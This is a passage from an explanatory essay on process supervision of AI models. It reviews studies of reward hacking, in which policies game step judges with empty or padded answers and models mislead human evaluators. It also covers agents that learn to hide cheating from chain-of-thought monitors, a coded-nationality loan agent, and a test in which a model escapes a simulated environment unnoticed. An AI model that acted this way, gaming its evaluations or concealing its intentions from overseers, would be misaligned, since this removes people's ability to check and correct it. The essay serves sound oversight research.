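Splitting a step would not help a model under MONA, because MONA never combines the scores of different steps. Adding an empty sentence would still help if the judge checked only for errors, but a judge who properly considered the rest of the task would give that sentence a low score.

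### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing step scores with taking their minimum in training. They trained a judge on PRM800K, the large set of human step labels, and used its scores to train Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems. The judge gave negative scores to wrong steps. Under the ordinary sum, the credit for a step is its own score plus all later scores. Under their alternative, called PURE, every step through the worst one receives that step's score as credit, and later steps receive none. They approximated this with weights that shrink all but the lowest scores.

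One solution in the training data had nine steps, and the first three only planned the work. The sum rule gave those three steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave the first wrong step −1.07. Training on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. The minimum rule gave all nine steps slightly negative credit, with the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

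Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30 percent on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3 percent. At around step 270, however, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had started to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the judge alone. Their judge reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless first step can't take into account that nothing follows.

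They got the best results by adding an answer key for 800 of the 8,000 problems, which kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent. But training still collapsed in a later run with the answer key, in which they doubled the weight of the judge's scores. At step 361, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and the collapse followed within five updates. The researchers then gave no reward to responses that a repetition measure flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the measure missed, much as the penalized agent in REALab learned to move blocks too slowly for the tampering detector to register.

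### Training against two public judges

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of publicly available judges under increasing pressure. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, so they used its last score to rate a whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score.

They began by editing existing solutions. Rephrasing, padding or condensing a solution barely changed either judge's score, as a developer would want. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen judge's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork judge's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the scores by 0.07 and 0.20 respectively, so both judges could approve a solution without seeing the problem it was meant to solve.

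Next, they searched for sequences of up to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. With the smallest Skywork judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best sequence raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the score from 0.31 to 0.92 on solutions to problems that the search had not used. These sequences were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The 7-billion-parameter Skywork judge was much more resistant, and the search failed against the Qwen judge.

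Finally, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American high school competition, with a judge's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to respond to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

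This sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest score is perfect. The Qwen judge had resisted the search for misleading tokens but failed completely in training. This is probably because the search could only add text to a flawed solution, whose errors still determined the lowest score, while the trained model could leave out the solution. Testing a judge against one kind of attack may therefore reveal little about how it will perform in training.

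With the Skywork judge, the model still wrote out mathematics, so its reward could in principle have come from better reasoning that fell just short of an answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by rephrasing the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score from the Skywork judge |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
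| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 percent, which came from wording the judge happened to score highly. The other 57 percent is not good evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems remained close to zero. Tiwari and colleagues describe the reasoning this judge encouraged as elaborate but flawed, and a paraphrase would preserve much of it.

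The experiment's main weakness is that the model solved only about one in thirty problems. This left almost no correct solutions to reinforce, so gaming the judge was by far the easiest way to a higher score. The problems were also too hard for the small Skywork judge to grade reliably. Rahman and colleagues report that on *ProcessBench* it scored 59.0 on grade-school problems but only 19.2 on the hardest set.

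The experiment therefore shows how badly a judge can fail under poor conditions, but it does not show how soon a more capable model would start gaming a judge suited to its problems. The PURE results partly answer that second question. The model in PURE could already solve 72 percent of a standard set of competition problems, and it improved for more than 200 steps before its responses became just as empty.

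### Padded, merged and appended steps

Models can game even judges that write out their reasons before scoring a step. Rahman and colleagues used 14-billion-parameter judges of this kind to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They tried several ways of turning the judge's verdicts into a reward, and the model learned a different trick for each.

In the simplest version, the judge checked every step and then gave the whole solution a final verdict of 1 or 0, which served as the reward. The model learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it had to work out how many minutes a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. Although the judge checked each step, it lost track of the original question and gave the solution full marks. Within 50 to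 100 training steps, the reward was perfect and accuracy on test problems was close to zero. A judge that gave a verdict without checking steps also failed, but not until about training step 400.

In the second version, the reward was

0.4 × (steps marked correct ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

The first term is the average from the opening example, and the model exploited it in the same way. For one problem about number bases, it wrote 19 steps early in training and 39 later. The longer solution used separate steps for obvious points, such as the fact that a number written in base b is a number in base b. Both solutions reached the right answer, so here the padding only wasted the reader's time. But padding can also hide errors. Another version was meant to withhold credit from steps whose verdict disagreed with the verdict on the whole solution. In that version, the judge marked fewer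 and fewer steps as wrong as the solutions grew longer.

A third version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its entire solution into one step. The judge still tried to read this as several steps, but it usually marked the first part as correct, and the model received the full reward.

Penalties based on the number of steps address padding and merging, and a developer can also leave the share of correct steps out of the reward. Rahman and colleagues fixed the appended problems with a strict format rule, under which a response received no reward unless it contained exactly one marked answer with no text after it. With this rule in place, the final verdict alone was a stable training signal. Using only the final verdict is practical, but it partly gives up on scoring steps, since every step in a solution then receives the same credit.

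*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the step information with a simpler rule. Its judge only finds the first mistake in a failed solution. Everything from that mistake on receives negative credit. The correct part before it receives no positive credit, to avoid length hacking, in which a model gains by writing more. For the same reason, *Cliff* treats a response that exceeds the length limit as wrong from its first word.

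Agents can game step scores by repeating the rewarded steps without finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, describes a judge that rewarded each turn for useful habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers solved this by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero partway through training, which left only the outcome reward.

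That remedy and the answer key in PURE both control approval hacking by bringing back outcome supervision, so an agent that can access its own evaluation would once again gain by tampering with it.

The researchers in all these studies noticed the gaming because they could compare the judge's scores with correct answers or completed tasks. Advocates recommend process supervision especially for work where no such check exists, such as long-range forecasting. If a model gamed the judge in that kind of work, a developer would see the scores rise and might well mistake this for progress.

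### People as judges

Human auditors have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes how this might happen gradually. An AI that proposes steps to an auditor will first learn to explain why it is proposing them, which is desirable. Explanations that score higher will then become more common, and Byrnes expects them to grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation. They may become outright disinformation where the auditor cannot check a claim.

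MONA would not prevent this, as Farquhar and colleagues accept, because the explanation and the approval belong to the same step.

The best-known experiment on people misled by a model trained for approval used ratings of whole answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human ratings supplies the reward. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

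After the model was trained with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, people approved of its answers about the story 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted wrong answers 70.2 percent of the time, up from 46.7 percent, and accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The model supported wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. It also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write, which resembles the program repair example at the start.

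*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 critique on ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on what caused this. It found that the original code never gave the reward model the story. The language model received only a short opening extract during training, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not determine whether its answers were correct.

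The critics reran one of the three setups with the full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward. With the newer model and the truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The critics also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not rerun that task or repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately given the judges limited information, though their paper does not mention this.

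The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but people who had the story in front of them still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The flawed setup also resembles the situation that worries Byrnes, in which a judge cannot check a claim and training can reward only how convincing it sounds. A person approving one step of a highly capable system's work may be no better able to check its claims than that reward model was to check answers about the stories.

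Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge its answers. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems that most of the participants could not solve. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 participants.

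| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning persuades people without informing them. People who saw the reasoning accepted more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so on average it helped them. The persuasive effect is clearer among people who found the reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7 percent of the answers but judged only 55.8 percent correctly. People who did not find it helpful accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

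Nobody had trained the model in this study to win these participants' approval, so the figures describe how people respond to ordinary reasoning text, before any of the drift that Byrnes predicts.

### Whether smaller steps help

Defenders of process supervision reply that a judge can check a small step more reliably than the finished work. Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They labeled their training data by having a model check each solution 16 times. A judge trained on the majority vote for each step scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 66.6 for one trained on the majority vote for the whole solution. The difference was larger when they used the judges in training. A judge that explained its view of each step led to an average accuracy of 41.1 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 33.5 percent for one that gave only a final verdict.

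But checking every step does not guarantee that the whole solution is sound. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the failures of both their judges to this limitation. The judges detect local features, such as fluent wording or an error in a single step, but not whether the solution is making progress.

Auditors also need context to judge small steps. Byrnes argues that when a project is well under way, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the next step is sensible without understanding everything that led to it. A proper audit could then be as hard as redoing the project up to that point. An auditor needs little outside context to check a line of algebra, but often needs much more to check a proposed change to a large program. The advantage of small steps will therefore probably shrink as projects become longer and the AI makes more of the earlier decisions.

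### Extra checking and critique

A judge can also use more computation on each verdict. Rahman and colleagues found that labels chosen by a vote over repeated checks matched their own marks on 788 steps 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for labels from a single check. Having the checker critique and revise its first verdict also improved the resulting judge, though less than voting did. Voting still helped when the model was checking solutions it had written itself. This is encouraging because a developer could use each new model to help check its own work, which would help the judge keep pace with a stronger policy.

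Repeating a check removes the checker's occasional mistakes, but not the mistakes it makes every time. In an extreme example from the same study, the researchers rewarded a model when its answer matched the most common of its own 16 attempts. Accuracy improved at first, but training collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give an identical wrong answer on every attempt.

Finding a mistake is often easier than solving a problem, which also helps judges. Han and colleagues tested this on 100 solutions, half of them wrong. Two open models could solve only 65 and 67 percent of the problems but judged 88 and 86 percent of the solutions correctly. A weaker judge may therefore be able to supervise a stronger model to some extent.

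The gap has limits. When Han and colleagues gave the judges an incorrect reference solution, accuracy fell to 60 and 51 percent for the two open models, where guessing would get 50, and to 81 percent for a stronger one. A judge that is confidently wrong about a problem is therefore of little use for checking another solution to it. To avoid this in training, they use the judge only on problems where an answer key confirms the judge's own solution, and use ordinary outcome supervision on the rest. This means their method does not supervise steps on problems the judge cannot solve, and there would be more of these for a policy that became more capable than its judge.

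Another way to help a judge is to train a model to write critiques of the work, but that model needs its own reward, which it can also game. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that earned rewards when its critiques matched those written by people. When the score counted how many of the human points the judge had covered, it wrote too many critiques. A score that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but the judge eventually learned to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose while the accuracy of its final judgments fell. The researchers then told the model comparing the critiques to check for repetition first, but this addresses only a trick they had already noticed.

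Impressive-looking work does not always mislead AI judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by language models on compliance tasks where evidence of any violation was always visible. Adding an elaborate record of the steps taken made some models confidently reject correct work, but it did not make the models miss more errors. In training, a judge with this bias would penalize thorough explanations. This is a different problem from manipulation, but it still distorts what the policy learns.

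### Hearing both sides

Debate is a proposed method for judging work that is too difficult for the judge to check alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In the study by Palod and colleagues, some participants read arguments for and against an answer, which is a simple version of debate. They accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, and more correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

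The improvement is small. Judges accepted wrong answers 46.9 percent of the time instead of 54.2 percent, and each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Judges were also no more accurate overall than people who read the model's written reasoning. One model wrote both sides, and nobody had trained it to win. The study therefore can't show whether judges still benefit when a skilled debater argues for the wrong side, which is the more important question for a stronger policy.

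The content of an explanation may matter as much as the number of sides it covers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied people checking factual claims with AI help. The explanations quoted relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. People who saw them did not rely on incorrect advice more than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because they could notice when the evidence failed to support the conclusion. Earlier studies had found that broad summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The researchers warn that selectively quoted evidence, a tactic evaluators reported in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, could also be very persuasive, and that stronger models may write more convincing misleading explanations.

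A developer could require an agent proposing a step to provide evidence that the judge can inspect directly, such as the relevant lines of code and the error they produce. The judge then relies less on the agent's account. But someone still has to look for evidence the agent left out, which gets harder as the agent's knowledge of the task grows beyond the judge's.

### Training the judge against its own failures

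Tiwari and colleagues recommend two defenses but did not test either. The first is adversarial training, which adds successful tricks to the judge's training data and labels them as bad. The second is combining judges that fail in different ways. Both are plausible defenses against the failures they found. A judge trained on the empty opening sentence with a low score would probably reject it, and a second judge that measured progress instead of errors might also reject it.

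It is less clear that such training could keep up with the policy's new exploits. The repetition measure in the PURE experiment was a much simpler defense than a retrained judge, but the model found a variation that it did not cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that judges and policies that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. If the judge and the policy start from the same model, as they might when a developer uses each new system to supervise itself, they may share many of those blind spots from the beginning.

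Tiwari and colleagues also recommend stress-testing a judge before relying on it, by training a policy against it. This would have exposed the Qwen judge's weakness within 100 training steps. The test requires an independent way to recognize bad work, such as an answer key in mathematics. For work the judge cannot understand, the developer would need experts with enough time to examine samples closely, and they could miss the tricks that fooled the judge.

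## Whether the approved steps are the reasoning that produced the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Step labels record only whether each written line is correct. Even if the judge never misreads a step, the labels don't measure faithfulness, because a model can write correct lines that had little to do with its answer.

### Text and computation

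A language model writes one token at a time. It computes each token through a long series of numerical operations on all the text so far, and a reader sees only the resulting token. Earlier lines can strongly affect the answer, because the model reads them as input and can keep intermediate results there, much as a person uses scratch paper. But the network may also arrive at an answer internally and then write the kind of derivation that usually precedes such an answer.

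In the earlier problem, there are four boxes of six eggs, and three eggs break. A model that had memorized the answer from its training data could still write that 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 3 = 21. A PRM would rightly score both steps as correct, though neither produced the answer.

The written steps can also be wrong when the reasoning behind them is sound. In the face-mask solution described at the start, both calculations were right (3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12), but the words around them were nonsense: Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" and a single day contains two days. Uesato and colleagues comment that training on final answers does not require the intermediate steps to make sense to a person, or to be correct as ordinary English. These phrases may well have misreported a sound calculation. If so, a step label would have penalized the wording, and the model could have satisfied the judge by changing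 only the wording.

In the same paper, Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They consider this especially important where a model might deceive people. They still found written reasoning useful, because people can directly supervise steps in natural language but not steps in activations.

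One proposed exception is a strictly modular system, which divides the reasoning among separate components. If the components exchange only text, the text must contain everything that one passes to the next. But a person may still not understand what the text conveys. In the MONA loan experiment, the agent made its decision from a written summary alone, and ordinary training still taught it to convey the applicant's nationality in a way the monitor missed.

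Byrnes raised a more general objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. Byrnes imagines an AI working on a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The AI thinks out of sight, prints its next step, carries it out, and thinks again. This is appealing because people seem to know what the AI is doing, since it does what the printouts say. Byrnes says this equivocates between a plan, which is what developers do in training and deployment, and a hope that the printouts will look sensible and that nothing more dangerous is going on behind them. The AI could instead use its hidden thinking to work out how to escape, then print a message designed to subvert the arrangement.

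Byrnes accepts that developers could work on that danger directly, for example with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The AI would then need to learn to dislike such schemes, not just getting caught. But Byrnes argues that if this worked, process supervision would not be what made the system safe.

### Why rewarding reasoning can make it less informative

Suppose the reward in the program repair task is the share of tests that pass, and that an honest repair passes 60 percent of them on average while cheating passes all of them. The developer adds a judge that reads the agent's reasoning and subtracts 0.5 from the reward if it finds an intention to cheat.

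| What the agent does | Test score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats, and its reasoning says so | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats, and its reasoning does not say so | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than open cheating. If the agent almost never cheats silently at first, early training will mostly replace open cheating with honest work, and the developer will see a real improvement. But whenever the agent tries silent cheating, it gets 0.4 more reward than it would for honest work, so longer training favors silent cheating. A larger penalty would not help, because it applies only to cheating the judge can already see. To prevent silent cheating, the developer would have to detect it in the actions themselves or stop rewarding the test score.

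Baker and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, tested this kind of penalty at OpenAI. They had one language model check the written reasoning of another, a coding agent, for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs. Even a weaker model could be an effective monitor, as GPT-4o was for o3-mini.

Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's training reward. Light optimization produced more capable and better aligned agents, but under heavier optimization the agents learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while they continued to hack. The researchers recommend that developers avoid strong optimization pressure directly on written reasoning. They accept that this means forgoing some improvement in behavior to keep the ability to monitor the model.

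The experiment is strong evidence against penalizing bad intentions in reasoning while an outcome reward still favors the bad behavior, but weaker evidence against process supervision in general. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing in training by hiding a plan to corrupt a later measurement, though it could still gain by hiding flaws in the current step.

Developers often combine process and outcome rewards. The PURE experiments, for instance, needed an answer key to stop the model from gaming its step judge. Combining them does little harm in mathematics. But if an agent can tamper with its tests, an outcome reward gives it a reason to cheat, and scoring its reasoning gives it a reason not to mention the cheating.

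### An accidental penalty at Google

Google observed a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a more detailed account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

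During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would then have been 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent decline would then have come from the model writing less about hacking, and little of it from the drop in mentioned hacks.

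The best evidence that the penalty caused the change is a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about equally often throughout training. However, this is only one pair of small runs. The penalty made the reasoning a much worse guide to the model's behavior, but a monitor could still have learned a lot from it, since nearly two thirds of the hacks in the penalized run were still visible in the reasoning at the end of training.

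The 11.2 percent at the start is also informative. Some hacks already went unmentioned before the penalty had had much effect.

### Concealment without a penalty

Farquhar and colleagues found a clearer case of this in 2025, while updating the MONA paper. Their agent conveyed loan applicants' nationality indirectly even when it was rewarded for stating it openly. In the main experiment, the agent lost reward if its summary revealed nationality, which seemed to explain why it used a code. But in one run they had accidentally reversed the sign of this term, so the agent could have earned up to an extra point per application for naming the nationality. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

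So concealment in this environment didn't require the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it came from ordinary safety training. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already very reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision before the experiment began, probably because its developers had trained it to avoid open displays of bias. An agent that never states the nationality can't discover that doing so would earn more reward. The model did try summaries whose tone varied with nationality, and the decision reward reinforced those.

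This explanation fits the monitor's records, which show that the summaries almost never triggered the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues also point to Arditi and colleagues, who found encoded reasoning in an unmonitored variant of the same task. But the explanation is still a guess, since nobody repeated the experiment with a model without safety training.

If the guess is right, avoiding penalties on reasoning may not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues describe a developer who first trains a model not to reason explicitly about deception, and later trains it on a task that rewards deception. The model might learn to deceive without writing any reasoning about deception. Each stage of training could look reasonable to the team responsible for it.

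MONA does remove the loan agent's motive for its kind of concealment, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could help prevent encoded reasoning. This protection covers messages that an agent passes from one scored step to another, but not thinking within a step, where a model's private reasoning and its proposal share the same score.

### How dependable written reasoning is in late 2026

One hope for monitoring is that a model's preferences about what to write matter less on hard tasks, because the model has to write a dangerous plan down somewhere if it is too complicated to work out internally. Whether that holds depends on how much a model can do without writing, which has changed quickly.

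The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

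Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out as their base models get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes.

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning. AISI's tests still support part of that finding. Recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The tests also don't show how often models do this without instructions. Newer models don't always have more control. Cheng notes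 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

Growth in unwritten reasoning matters for process supervision even if no model intends to hide anything. Ought's version of the proposal depends on models doing little opaque computation between visible steps. When a model could do internally only what would take a student a few minutes, a page of short steps accounted for much of its reasoning on a hard problem. If it can do what would take a student 40 minutes, the same page may leave out most of its reasoning. Adding more steps wouldn't necessarily help, because a model can write more lines without showing more of its reasoning.

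### Two uses for the same text

Process supervision, as Lightman and colleagues practiced it, rewards reasoning that a judge considers good. Safety monitoring needs reasoning that shows what a model is likely to do, including when that is bad. The reward penalizes a model for revealing bad reasoning, so it is hard to use the same text for both training and monitoring.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as an unusual but possibly fragile opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect this opportunity. Some developers have since adopted a stricter rule. Google, for example, does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and cites a penalty it applied by accident to illustrate why. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI give similar advice.

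How serious the conflict is depends on what the steps are for. Sometimes the steps are part of the product. If the developer only wants a sound mathematical proof, a judge can score each line, and it doesn't matter whether the model had already worked out the answer in its activations, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. The same is true of a program that someone intends to read and maintain.

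Faithfulness is essential when the steps serve as evidence about something else, such as why an agent requested access to a server. A sensible explanation should reassure a judge only if it is the real reason. Faithfulness also matters because advocates of Ought's version of process supervision expect more from it than a quality check. They expect people to trust a system based on understanding how it works.

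It is unclear how far the OpenAI and Google results extend to rewards for correct mathematics. Both involved penalties related to cheating, which give a model something specific to leave out. A reward for valid algebra gives a model much less reason to hide a motive. But that reward could still teach it to write standard derivations regardless of how it found its answers, and judges' sensitivity to wording makes this more likely. A developer might then lose useful information, such as a confused line that shows the model guessed.

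### Leaving private reasoning unscored

One proposed way out is to divide the model's text into a private part and a public part, and to supervise only the public part:

1. The model reasons in a private scratchpad.
2. It writes a proposed action, together with the reasons and evidence for it.
3. A judge who has not seen the scratchpad scores the proposal, before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that score. No reward depends on what the scratchpad contains.
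5. A separate monitor reads the scratchpad. It can stop an action or alert a person, but its verdict never enters the reward.

This arrangement is compatible with Karnofsky's version of process supervision and keeps MONA's protection against outcome tampering, because neither requires people to see the AI's thinking. In Google's comparison run, the model kept mentioning its hacks when the reasoning had no direct effect on the reward, which gives the arrangement some support.

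MONA has a further advantage over ordinary training when a monitor can block actions. Under ordinary training, an agent whose action is blocked usually fails its task and loses later reward, so training favors reasoning that doesn't alarm the monitor, even without an explicit penalty. Under MONA, a block doesn't change the proposal's score if the judge has already given it. A developer would also have to make sure that the block didn't affect any instantaneous reward from the task.

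The most obvious drawback of showing the judge only a proposal is that the judge can reject it but cannot tell the model where its thinking went wrong. Lightman and colleagues got better scorers from step labels because the labels located the error in a long solution. The developer could ask for a full derivation in the public part and score that, which works well for mathematics, but this would again score text that the model writes for a judge.

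Training also shapes the private reasoning, because standard algorithms reinforce everything the model generated on the way to a score, including the scratchpad. Suppose the agent considers what the judge is likely to overlook, then writes a proposal that exploits it. If the judge approves, training makes both the proposal and the reasoning behind it more likely. The judge's approval is an outcome score for the private reasoning, so the arrangement does little to prevent approval hacking within a step, although it gives the monitor a better chance of seeing it in the scratchpad.

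The same network writes both the proposals and the scratchpad, so if training teaches it to leave certain considerations out of its proposals, it may start to leave them out of its scratchpad too. The reversed-sign loan result makes this plausible, if Farquhar and colleagues are right that earlier training on acceptable language shaped what the agent later wrote.

The judge also has less information. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could do far better when it saw an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions, and AISI's tests suggest that actions are becoming less informative to a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that when researchers told Claude Mythos 5.2 to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment, 45 percent of the attempts it carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

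This measures what the model could do when told to, and doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted. The researchers tested a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off, and the 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A judge who scores proposals has some advantages over that monitor, including the chance to demand evidence before the model acts. Still, the result is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on people understanding an action without knowing the reasons for it.

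Unscored reasoning could also become uninformative by itself, since no reward keeps it readable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a different kind of reward to deal with this. Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, whether the output is good or bad. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

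I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

R is the reasoning and Y is the output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The mutual information is the difference between them. Suppose an agent cheats half the time and the only question is whether it will cheat, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the reasoning always makes this clear, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning reveals half of the cheating and otherwise reads like honest work, the mutual information is about 0.31 bits. If it reads the same either way, the mutual information is zero. The agent therefore scores highest by being open about cheating rather than by appearing honest.

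The method needs no monitor or labels, so it doesn't train a model to satisfy a particular judge. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had been trained in a way that compressed its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The method improved monitoring of all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

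These encouraging results suggest that a blanket rule against rewarding reasoning may be too broad. But mutual information can be high even when a person can't understand the connection. The loan agent's coded summaries were highly informative about its decisions, so this kind of reward would have scored them well.

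## What step supervision costs against outcome-trained reasoning models

A developer who wants MONA's protection against tampering has to stop later results from reinforcing earlier steps. If this makes models much weaker, competitors who keep training on results will overtake that developer. Researchers made predictions about this loss of capability in 2022 and 2023, shortly before developers used outcome rewards to train the first reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

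### Predictions from before the reasoning models

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought described process and outcome supervision as two attractors, meaning that a system built one way tends to stay that way. They thought outcome supervision was the stronger attractor, because a developer who starts by dividing a task into sensible parts can nearly always raise the overall score by tuning all the parts together. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood, and it becomes hard to go back.

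Stuhlmüller and Byun suggested that an advanced process-based system might resist this. One component would propose changes and give reasons, and another would check them. If the first proposed changing some weights just because results improved, the second would refuse, because the change would make each part's role less clear. They acknowledged that this pull was weaker, since it works only within a single system and needs a fairly clear line between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't. A commenter doubted that it would work at all, asking why the people who maintain a system would add such a rule when they are under strong pressure to improve its results. The commenter thought modular designs were more likely to win by being cheaper. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could reuse a general vision network instead of training a complete system for one arm.

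In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were ahead, but mainly because most software used little machine learning, and only for small jobs such as ranking search results. History favored outcome-based systems, since in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive again. Stuhlmüller and Byun called the race between the two approaches "up in the air", and thought it would be good enough if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the world.

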